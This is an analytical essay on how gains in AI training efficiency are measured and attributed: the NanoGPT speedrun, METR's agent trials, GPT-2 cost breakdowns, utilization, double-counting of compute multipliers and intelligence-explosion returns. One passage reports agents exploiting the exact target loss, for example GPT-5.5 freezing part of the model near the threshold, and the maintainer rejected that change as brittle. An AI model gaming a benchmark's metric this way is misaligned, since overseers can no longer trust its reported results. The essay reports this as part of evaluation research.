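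Progress also became more expensive. In its July study, METR estimates that before record 19 a 1% speedup cost about $200 in human labour, not counting the work of the researchers who had published the ideas. After that it cost about $2,500. The second figure comes from interviews and from an AI system's estimates:

- Two frequent contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records that added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per percentage point.
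- Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and estimated 10 hours per point. Its estimates for the same six records had been too low by comparison with the contributors', so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours.
- At $150 per hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Somewhat surprisingly, the price then stayed about the same while the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates also leave out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

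### AI agents on slow and fast programs

The same dependence affects tests of how well AI systems can optimize training. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and measures how much faster they can make it. The speedup was about 3x in May 2025. By April 2026 it was about 52x, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, which cites Anthropic's essay "When AI Builds Itself". The task appears to be the one that Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes as optimizing a model on a CPU-only node.

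If the starting program stayed the same, the rise in speedup from 3-fold to 52-fold reflects a large improvement in the AI models. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient that program was. It ran at least 52 times slower than necessary, and if the faster versions performed the same operations, it used no more than 2% of the processors' capacity. Nobody would run a large training job with such a program, so the result does not show that Anthropic's own training became 52 times more efficient.

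METR tested agents at the other extreme, starting them from record 78, a program that almost two years of public competition had reduced to 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to $10,000 and five days, with 32 H100s for experiments, which used 70–90% of the money.

| Starting program | Who improved it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training code | Claude, May 2025 | about 3 |
| Anthropic's training code | Claude, April 2026 | about 52 |
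| Speedrun, record 1 (45 minutes) | Competitors, by March 2026 | 31 |
| Speedrun, record 21 (3.0 minutes) | Competitors, by March 2026 | 2.1 |
| Speedrun, record 78 (85.56 seconds) | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.015 |
| Speedrun, record 78 (85.56 seconds) | GPT-5.5 | about 1.01 |

The gains in the agents' own logs were larger, but training times vary from run to run, and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will keep some that were fast only by chance. METR therefore ran each promising version at least 40 more times. In these reruns, the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared completely.

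METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Assuming human work costs $2,500 per 1% speedup, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These values depend heavily on the assumed cost. They fall to $120 and $160 if a 1% speedup costs $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if it costs $10,000. The measured speedup of 1 to 1.5% doesn't depend on this assumption.

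The agents' changes included both kinds of gain. GPT-5.5 used the timing of training steps to identify slow data loading and rewrote it, which saved about 0.4% without changing the training. Opus 4.8 rebalanced the stages of training so that the model reached the target about 60 steps sooner, which saved 0.6–0.8%, and narrowed the attention window in the last stage, which saved about 0.6%. Other changes exploited the exact target loss of 3.28. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer rejected that change as brittle but would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

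Record 78 was a hard starting point partly because other AI systems had already worked on the code. By April 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a human. Two of them improved kernels, and in a third, the agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings for months.

Starting from an older public record leaves agents more room for improvement, but they may now remember the published solutions. METR also ran agents from record 12, which takes about five minutes, but left those runs out of its main results because the agents seemed to know what came next. Claude Opus 4.7 referred to "known speedrun improvements" and introduced the techniques of records 14 and 19. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) had reported that agents struggled to reproduce the speedrun's improvements even with detailed hints.

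METR's agents were general-purpose models in a setup that METR considers inefficient, so their results are not an upper limit. In June, Recursive's system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% gain from an even faster starting point. At METR's rate, human contributors would have needed about $7,500 worth of time to match that gain.

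## Dividing up the fall in the cost of training GPT-2

The speedrun began in 2024 with software that was already good, so it can't show how much utilization had improved before then. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019, and by January 2026 matching that model cost almost 600 times less. Gundlach and Byrnes have each tried to divide this fall among hardware, algorithms and utilization. Neither had a measured utilization for the 2019 run, so their estimates of utilization's contribution depend on their assumptions about everything else.

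### Three prices and two tests

The usual cost figures all come from Karpathy and refer to the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, which comes to $43,008. His own llm.c program trained a model of the same size in 2024, in 24 hours on one node of eight H100s. The node cost $28 an hour, or $672 in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. (The $576 in the previous section is probably the same run priced at $24 an hour.)

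The latest figures come from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), an open-source program that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Its leaderboard records how long it takes, on the same kind of node, to pretrain a model that beats GPT-2.

| Run | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost | Test on which it matched GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3s | 168 | $256 | $43,000 | – |
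| llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 | $28 | $672 | HellaSwag |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $24 | $73 | CORE |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $24 | $48 | CORE |

A software vendor's blog post, Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, mentions a still later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40.

The 2024 run targeted HellaSwag, a single test of sentence completion, while the 2026 run targeted CORE, an average of 22 evaluations of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on CORE, and the January nanochat model scored 0.2585. Neither test measures prediction error on ordinary text, so training data that resemble the test can lower the cost of reaching the target without making the model better in general. Gundlach suspects that FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages Karpathy used in 2024, may simply be closer to what HellaSwag tests.

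The costs also depend on how the developer rents the chips. According to a copy of nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, the $73 run would cost about $20 on spot instances, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at any time. This lowers the cost by a factor of 3.6 with no technical change. The $43,000 is also a list price, and OpenAI may have paid less.

### Gundlach's remainder

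Gundlach compares 2019 with 2024. He starts from a cost of $43,000 to $50,000, where the higher figure comes from OpenGPT-2, an early replication by other researchers, and removes two factors:

- **Hardware.** A TPU v3 device had a peak of 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour, or 52.5 TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent. Gundlach gives the H100 1,979 TFLOP/s for $3.44, or 575. The ratio is 11, which he rounds to 10.
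- **Operations.** He assumes that OpenAI trained on 100 billion tokens. Karpathy needed about a third as many for a model of the same size, which gives a factor of 3.

Dividing $50,000 by 10 and then by 3 leaves $1,667, which is 2.5 times what Karpathy paid. Starting from $43,000 instead gives a factor of 2.1. Gundlach settles on roughly 2.25 and attributes it to utilization and other systems gains. He warns that the prices and the token count could each be off by a factor of four, so the true factor could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

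The figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s is almost certainly the wrong input, because it is the H100's 16-bit peak for matrices that are half zeros. Karpathy's program used dense matrices, for which the peak is 989 TFLOP/s. Using that figure lowers the hardware factor from 11 to 5.5 and raises the remainder to between 3.9 and 4.5.

The sparse peak also affected Gundlach's choice of token count. He considered that GPT-2 might have trained on twice as many tokens, but rejected this because the remainder then fell below one, which would mean systems had got worse since 2019. Starting from $43,000, his figures give 43,000 / 11 / 6 / 672 = 0.97. With the dense peak, the same calculation gives 1.9, which is reasonable.

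### What $8 an hour bought

Karpathy describes the 2019 hardware as 32 TPU v3 "chips". But the $8 on Google's price list bought a device, a board with four chips, and 420 TFLOP/s is the peak of the whole board. OpenAI could therefore have used either of two machines:

- With 32 devices, it had 128 chips at $256 an hour, and the cost of $43,000 is right.
- With 32 chips, it had eight devices at $64 an hour. The run then cost $10,752, and the fall in cost to January 2026 was a factor of 147, not 589.

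The first is more likely, because Tom's Hardware mentions a reported cost of $256 an hour for GPT-2, which fits 32 devices at $8 an hour each. This is not conclusive, since someone may have calculated the $256 from those two figures.

Gundlach's hardware factor correctly pairs the device's price with its peak throughput. An analyst who took the word "chips" literally but kept the $8 price would credit the TPU with only 105 TFLOP/s. The hardware factor would then be 22 instead of 5.5, and the remainder would be a quarter as large.

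### How many times GPT-2 read its data

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, which Epoch AI converts to about 8 billion words, or 10.7 billion tokens. Models of that period often made several passes over their data, and OpenAI did not report how many GPT-2 made. Epoch AI considers 12 the most likely number but puts the average of the plausible values at about 20. Karpathy's 100 billion tokens would equal a little over nine passes over GPT-2's data.

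Gundlach uses 10 passes but thinks the true number could be three times higher or lower. Training operations grow in proportion to the number of passes. If GPT-2 made 20, its training took twice as many operations in the same week on the same machine, so its utilization was twice as high and had less room to improve.

It is also debatable whether making fewer passes over the text counts as using better data. FineWeb-Edu is large enough that Karpathy didn't have to repeat it. Gundlach points out that OpenAI could have collected more text and trained more efficiently even if the added text had been no better. Either way, the saving belongs under operations, and it distorts the utilization estimate only if the analyst gets its size wrong.

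### The utilization of the 2019 run

OpenAI published no utilization figure for GPT-2, and the PaLM team's comparison of earlier models starts with GPT-3. But Karpathy's figures are enough for a calculation, if the machine was 32 devices and the model read 100 billion tokens:

- Operations required: 6 × 1.56 billion × 100 billion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁰.
- Operations available: 32 × 420 trillion × 604,800 seconds ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹.
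- Utilization: about 12%.

The same method gives a utilization of about 44% for the 2024 run. Karpathy's program took 32,000 steps of about a million tokens each, which required 3.0 × 10²⁰ operations. At their dense peak, the eight H100s could have performed 6.8 × 10²⁰ in 24 hours. These figures leave out attention, which would add at most a tenth to the operation counts. By these figures, utilization rose by a factor of 3.8 over the five years.

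The table repeats the calculation for other token counts and for the smaller machine. "Gain" is the factor by which utilization rose to reach 44%.

| Tokens GPT-2 read | Utilization with 32 devices | Gain by 2024 | Utilization with 32 chips | Gain by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion | 4% | 11 | 15% | 2.9 |
| 100 billion | 12% | 3.8 | 46% | 0.95 |
| 200 billion | 23% | 1.9 | 92% | 0.5 |
| 300 billion | 34% | 1.3 | Over 100% | Impossible |

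The extremes are hard to believe. No known large run of the period came near 92%, and 4% would have been very poor for a laboratory paying for a week of computing. Other early runs make the middle of the second column more plausible. GPT-3 reached 21.3% on V100s, and DeepMind's Gopher reached 32.5% on TPU v3s two years later. If GPT-2 ran on 32 devices at between 12% and 34%, utilization rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.8 by 2024. Gundlach's 2.25 is inside this range, but it is too low for a run of 100 billion tokens.

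A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives a reason to prefer the lower end. The commenter says TPUs reach about 95% of their peak in a pure matrix multiplication and GPUs about 60%, so the move from TPUs to H100s would itself have lowered utilization. But these percentages are for single operations, and the commenter concedes that OpenAI's run as a whole may have been very inefficient.

### Why a remainder is so uncertain

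The 12% looks like a direct measurement, but it uses the same number of devices, the same hours and the same token count as the cost comparison. Dividing 44% by 12% must therefore give the same answer as the method of remainders with corrected inputs:

utilization gain = fall in cost / (hardware factor × operations factor)

Dividing the 64-fold fall in cost by a hardware factor of 5.4, based on Karpathy's rental price, and an operations factor of 3.1 again gives 3.8, but this agreement confirms only the arithmetic.

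Any mistake in the three inputs carries over into the estimated utilization gain. Using the sparse peak doubled the hardware factor and so halved the estimated gain, although the choice of peak has nothing to do with how well anyone used a chip. A discount that OpenAI received from Google, or a wrong guess about the number of passes, would also distort the estimate. An analyst couldn't spot such an error from the result alone, because a gain of 2 and a gain of 4 both look reasonable.

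Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 in the worst case. If the errors are independent and some cancel, the typical combined error is a factor of about 3.3, which still leaves a range from 1.1 to 13. The range is wide because the gain is small compared with the factors around it. An error of a factor of two hardly affects the conclusion that costs fell enormously, but it can make the difference between a large improvement in utilization and almost none.

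Utilization cannot exceed 100%, which rules out the last entry in the table and makes the one above it very unlikely. Price changes and savings in operations have no such limit, so if an analyst divided out everything else and attributed the remainder to better data, a mistake would not produce an impossible value.

An independent figure for utilization in 2019 would require the speed of the original run, such as the number of tokens it processed per second. OpenAI's training logs would be enough to calculate it. Without them, someone could estimate the speed by timing a model of GPT-2's size on a TPU v3 with software from 2019. Even then, utilization over the whole run could be lower than the steady speed suggests, because the 168 hours may include restarts and evaluation. Nanochat's recorded time excludes evaluation and logging.

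### Byrnes's four factors

Byrnes considers the longer period, from 2019 to the $73 run of January 2026. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he suggests that the 600-fold fall might be the product of four factors:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data) = 600

"Optimizations" lower the cost without reducing the number of operations, so this factor is the closest to a gain in utilization. Byrnes offers the split as a sanity check on whether his modest estimates of algorithmic progress could be consistent with such a large fall in cost, and says he did not examine the details.

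Rental prices support Byrnes's hardware factor of 6.3. Byrnes takes the factor from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rise by 30% a year, which compounds to 1.3⁷ = 6.3 over seven years. An H100 rented at $3 an hour provides 330 dense TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent, and 330 / 52.5 is also 6.3.

The other three factors are guesses that have to multiply to about 100, and many other sets of numbers would too. For example, 10 for algorithms, 1 for optimizations and 10 for data would give utilization no role. The split therefore shows that Byrnes's view is compatible with the fall in cost, but is not evidence for the 2.5.

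Nanochat's records allow a better test, because the program counts its own operations. The documentation on Mintlify gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds for the January run. Eight H100s could have performed 8.7 × 10¹⁹ in that time, so utilization was 50%. Only the 2019 end remains uncertain:

| Split of the fall from 2019 to January 2026 | Hardware | Fewer operations | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
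| Byrnes | 6 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 32 devices, 100 billion tokens | 6.3 | 22 | 4.3 |
| 32 devices, 200 billion tokens | 6.3 | 43 | 2.2 |

Byrnes's 40 is the product of his factors for algorithms and data. His 2.5 would be correct if GPT-2 ran at 20% utilization. That corresponds to about 174 billion tokens, or 16 passes, which is well within Epoch AI's range. Any number between about 2 and 4, including his 2.5, is a good guess.

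Operation counts can't separate the factor of 40 into 5 for algorithms and 8 for data. In the one relevant comparison on the nanochat leaderboard, a switch from FineWeb-Edu to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset in March 2026 cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours on the same hardware. The change in data gave a speedup of 1.37 times, or slightly less, since the new model beat GPT-2 by a smaller margin. This comparison doesn't show how much better FineWeb-Edu was than OpenAI's 2019 training text.

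The uncertainty is much smaller for the period after 2024, because the hardware was the same and both operation counts are known. From $672 to $73, the cost fell by a factor of 9.2:

1.17 (cheaper rental) × 6.9 (fewer operations) × 1.14 (utilization) = 9.2

Part of the 6.9 may reflect the change of test from HellaSwag to CORE. But most of the fall clearly comes from fewer operations, as it did in the speedrun. Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun. The utilization gain is so small that a difference in how attention is counted could account for most of it.

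## How the same engineering gain can be counted twice

The GPT-2 estimates started from a known total and divided it among several causes. Forecasts of AI progress usually multiply the growth of training compute by the rate of algorithmic progress instead. An improvement in utilization can be counted in both factors, because developers and outside researchers distinguish compute from algorithms in different ways.

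### Amodei's multipliers and Byrnes's objection

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes model performance as a curve that rises with the money spent on training. A compute multiplier shifts that curve. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Some multipliers come from changes to the architecture and others from running the model more efficiently on its hardware. Amodei writes that every leading developer regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. He guesses that the curve now shifts about fourfold per year.

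It is unclear whether Amodei's fourfold yearly rate includes cheaper chips. He starts from the factor of 1.68 per year that his team published in 2020, and says that progress has probably sped up since and that the older figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He also writes that new generations of hardware shift the curve, and later calls the fourfold rate the historical trend of the cost curve, which suggests that the rate includes hardware.

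Byrnes suspects that the figure rests partly on double-counting. His example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is a company that trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back up to 60%. Amodei might count this recovery as a compute multiplier of 1.5. Byrnes would rather count it as compute, because utilization is only back where it started and the company has more chips.

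The example doesn't specify how many chips the company buys. With three times as many, the numbers are:

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Operations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cluster | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| New cluster, old software | 3 | 40% | 2 |
| New cluster, new software | 3 | 60% | 3 |

Compute grew by a factor of 3, with hardware contributing a factor of 2 and software a factor of 1.5. An analyst who multiplies the 3 from a record of training compute by the 1.5 from the engineers' list of multipliers gets 4.5, which counts the software gain twice. If the same growth and the same error recurred every year for five years, compute would grow 243-fold, but the analyst would report 1,845-fold growth.

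Byrnes thinks something like this must be happening because Amodei's rate is so high. Fourfold per year for seven years is a factor of about 16,000, and Byrnes takes Amodei to believe the factor is at least 3,000. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a net rise in it could explain little of that. The combined gain from repairing repeated losses has no such limit, and twenty repairs that each improve utilization by a factor of 1.5 multiply to more than 3,000.

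Some readers objected that Amodei was guessing today's rate, which may be much higher than the average since 2018. Byrnes partly conceded this but pointed out that just three of the tenfold multipliers would give a factor of 1,000. He also considered that better data or longer texts might account for some of the total. Amodei's essay doesn't explain how Anthropic combines its multipliers, so the charge that the company double-counts is a plausible guess.

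### Why the dollar curve is consistent

Amodei's own use of the figure avoids the error because his curve relates performance to dollars, and the repair is a real gain in performance per dollar. If the company in the example had kept its old software and utilization had stayed at 40%, it would have needed 4.5 times its original number of chips to perform three times the operations. The figure of 4.5 is therefore correct for the budget the old software would have required, but not for the growth in compute.

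He applied the rate to DeepSeek-V3, whose low training cost had surprised many people. At a rate of fourfold per year, he expected a model as good as the previous year's US models to cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend. This comparison of training costs does not involve the growth of compute.

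The error arises only if someone multiplies Amodei's factor by the growth in training operations. In that case hardware may be counted twice as well as utilization. Suppose the 4 includes a 30% annual rise in operations per dollar, the Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes used for GPT-2, and a 10% annual rise in utilization. The part due to needing fewer operations is then 4 / (1.3 × 1.1) = 2.8. According to Epoch AI, training compute in frontier models has grown about 4.2-fold per year, so:

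- Effective compute grows by 4.2 × 2.8 = 11.8 per year.
- The analyst who uses Amodei's factor gets 4.2 × 4 = 16.8 per year.
- After five years, the analyst's total is six times too high.

The figure of 2.8 also matches a well-known estimate based on counting operations, but the inputs are so rough that the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Studies that count operations

Byrnes opens his essay with three published rates that seem to confirm one another. They correspond to halving times of 8 months, 6 months (Amodei's) and 7½ months for the required compute or cost. He argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the three rates measure different things. They also differ in how they account for utilization.

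The simplest method of measuring algorithmic progress leaves out hardware utilization. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image classifiers at OpenAI until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each classifier, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them. The total fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.68-fold per year, the rate that Amodei cites from his team. The calculation includes neither time nor price, so a run gives the same result at 20% utilization as at 60%.

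Hernandez and Brown list better utilization, better kernels and lower precision among the gains they don't count, which is one reason they give why their 44-fold figure may understate progress. They cite DawnBench, a contest whose entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a somewhat higher standard from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. The cost fell 184-fold, while the operations needed for that standard had fallen only tenfold in four years. If the entrants saved no more operations than that, a factor of 18 came from cheaper or faster hardware and better use of it. The original entry may also have been slow, which would inflate the gain as a slow starting program does in the speedrun.

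"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates growth in effective compute by multiplying a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the operations used in the largest training runs, which gives 7.5 million. This is valid because any contribution from utilization is counted only in the 300,000. The paper then splits the 300,000 into faster hardware, estimated from Moore's law, and a remainder it calls spending and parallelization. It has no separate term for utilization, so any change in utilization is included in that remainder.

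Language models are too expensive to retrain in this way, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to 231 published models instead. In simplified form, it is

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameters and effective data are its actual parameters and data, each multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and grows by a fixed percentage with each later year of publication. A 2023 model therefore behaves like a larger 2013 model trained on more text. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

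The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Its inputs are parameters, tokens, test scores and dates, so utilization cannot affect the result directly. Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic improvement in their introduction, but their compute formula gives the same value whichever attention kernel a developer uses. Unless the developer uses the kernel to train on longer texts, its benefit counts as compute, which they estimate explains 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

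Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations by experiment, again counting operations. They state that such counts omit the benefits of FlashAttention and of pipeline and tensor parallelism. The gains from innovations tested one at a time multiplied to 21.7, but testing the same innovations together gave a gain of only 7.9. A developer that measures the compute multiplier for each improvement separately and multiplies the results could therefore overstate its progress by a factor of almost three, even if it counts no gain twice.

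They also found that the advantage of the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, over the older LSTM grows with the size of the run. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gives figures from this work in an Epoch AI newsletter post. The advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so it grew about fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold.

Utilization can therefore affect measures of algorithmic progress indirectly. If the same relation held for large runs, a team that raised utilization by a factor of 1.5 and performed 1.5 times as many operations as a result would also increase its measured advantage over an LSTM by about 18%. A study would count that increase as algorithmic progress even though the algorithm was the same. This is an inference from scaling experiments that were tiny by current standards.

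### Accounts of compute and studies of prices

Epoch AI has broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 into three trends. Each year, chip speed grew 1.41-fold, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. In Byrnes's example, this method would attribute the whole threefold increase to the number of chips and show neither the fall to 40% nor the repair.

Training operations are the product of these three factors and utilization, but the data are too patchy to infer growth in utilization from the other trends. The three trends multiply to 3.65-fold growth per year, while compute grew 4.17-fold per year, which suggests that utilization rose by 14% per year. But Epoch AI's data had different gaps for each trend. Among the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold per year, and the same calculation gives a 2% annual fall in utilization. Epoch AI's direct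 estimate of a 10% annual rise would make utilization responsible for 7% of the growth in compute, with an interval from 0% to 12%.

Studies of prices can attribute the same engineering gain to algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running finished models, not training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

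They then tried to isolate the technical part. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. They therefore divided the price trend for open-weight models alone by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 per year, which they interpreted as algorithmic progress.

The study defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations a task requires, but a remainder calculated from prices also includes everything else that makes serving cheaper. If providers raised their utilization from 20% to 30% in a year, that would explain a factor of 1.5 of the threefold remainder, and the required operations would have fallen by a factor of only 3 / 1.5 = 2. Lower precision would have a similar effect if the hardware trend doesn't already include it. Utilization may have plenty of room to rise, since it can be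 only a few per cent during text generation. The study has no data on the providers' utilization, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The table shows where each method puts three kinds of gain.

| Source | What it measures | Faster or cheaper chips | Restored utilization | Fewer operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Dollars to reach a score | Probably in the multiplier | In the multiplier | In the multiplier |
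| Hernandez and Brown | Operations to match AlexNet | Compute | Compute | Algorithms |
| Ho and colleagues | Parameters and tokens to reach a loss | Compute | Compute | Algorithms, including better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Operations to reach a loss | Compute | Compute | Algorithms |
| Epoch AI | Growth of training operations | Hardware (chip speed) | Compute, but not shown in the split | Not measured |
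| *The Price of Progress* | Dollars to run a benchmark | Hardware | Algorithms | Algorithms |

The figures from the three studies that count operations can safely be multiplied by the growth in training compute. Amodei's figure should instead be multiplied by the growth in spending, and the result read as the budget that the old methods would have needed. Because the price study measures the cost of using models rather than making them, its factor of 3 should not be multiplied by the growth in training compute.

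### When analysts assume utilization

A second distortion affects even studies that count only operations. When developers don't publish parameter and token counts, analysts who estimate operations from chips and training time have to assume a utilization rate. Sevilla and colleagues once recommended assuming 30% for language models and 40% for other models, but said they were unsure which rate was best. When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI now bases its estimate on comparable models from around the same time.

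Suppose the chips in a training run could have performed 10²⁶ operations at their peak rate. The true utilization was 30%, but the analyst assumes 45%. Training a model of the same quality with an earlier year's methods would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

| | True value | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30% | 45% |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Operation efficiency | 3 | 2 |
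| Effective compute | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate of compute is too high and the estimate of efficiency too low by the same factor, here 1.5, as in the earlier example of Beam. Effective compute is unaffected because the model's performance determines it. The mistake therefore doesn't matter for a forecast that needs only effective compute, but it does matter for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing.

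The effect on an annual rate depends on how the error changes over time. If the estimates for all models are too high by the same factor, the error cancels and the trend is right. If only the newest model's estimate is wrong, the effect depends on the length of the comparison. Over one year, an error of a factor of 1.5 turns a threefold gain in efficiency into a twofold one. Over nine years, the same error changes the annual rate by less than 5%. Estimates from short periods are therefore the most affected, and people use them to judge whether progress has recently accelerated.

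The study by Ho and colleagues avoids this problem by using published parameter and token counts, but estimates that include recent closed models can't always do so. In Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure for Mistral Large comes from the known training cost and a cloud provider's price, which adds uncertainty about the price. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from its benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a list of large models but circular in a study of efficiency, because a model whose compute is inferred by comparing its scores with those of other models will appear about as efficient as they are, regardless of its actual efficiency.

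### Errors larger than a factor of 1.5

Other problems can change estimates of algorithmic progress much more than utilization does. In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates for pretraining with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold per year. His own best guess, which also covers later stages of training, is 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Small choices about the starting point can matter as much as a typical error in utilization. AlexNet originally trained for 90 passes over its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold, a factor of about 1.5. They also changed how the newer models' learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4.

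The choice of reference algorithm can determine whether efficiency appears to grow. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of sparse Transformers that grow larger every year but are otherwise the same. The models' efficiency grows by 63% per year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of a dense Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, whose benefits both increase with scale, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is well below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend. It is also sensitive to the measured slopes, since the largest runs it describes used far more compute than the experiments.

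Better data is another large factor, and most operation counts include it under algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading term for the progress that compute doesn't explain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tests a similar idea by varying the model and the data separately. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Patel and Han report that, on what they call a naive reading, better data accounted for most of the progress.

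The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, with a claimed tenfold gain for the best new one. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can have an even larger effect. In an example from Epoch AI's post, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's operations and leave out the compute that went into the larger model. This understates the compute by a factor of about 30, compared with an error of a factor of 1.5 from a poor guess about utilization.

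Statistical estimates are also subject to selection bias. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some have better algorithms and data than others, and those developers may also have more compute, so the fit can attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or vice versa. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

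A one-off mistake about utilization is minor in a long trend compared with errors of this size. The double-counting that Byrnes describes is more serious because it can recur with every new cluster, and the errors can compound.

### Estimated returns to research

The rate of efficiency progress matters particularly in the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research cause a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in chips or human staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two conditions for this. AI systems must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and they must get more research done per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do.

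Each condition depends on the return to research, which is the number of times the output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must exceed 1. If the return on efficiency is 1.2, a doubling of research more than doubles the supply of automated research, which is more than enough for the next doubling. If it is 0.8, each doubling supplies too little research for the next. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. The explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

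The estimate is so close to the threshold that even small accounting errors could matter. Returns depend on the logarithm of the growth rate. If a calculation uses efficiency progress of 3-fold per year, adding the weak 10% annual rise in utilization raises the rate to 3.3-fold and the return by about 9%. Using Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold instead of 3-fold roughly doubles the return.

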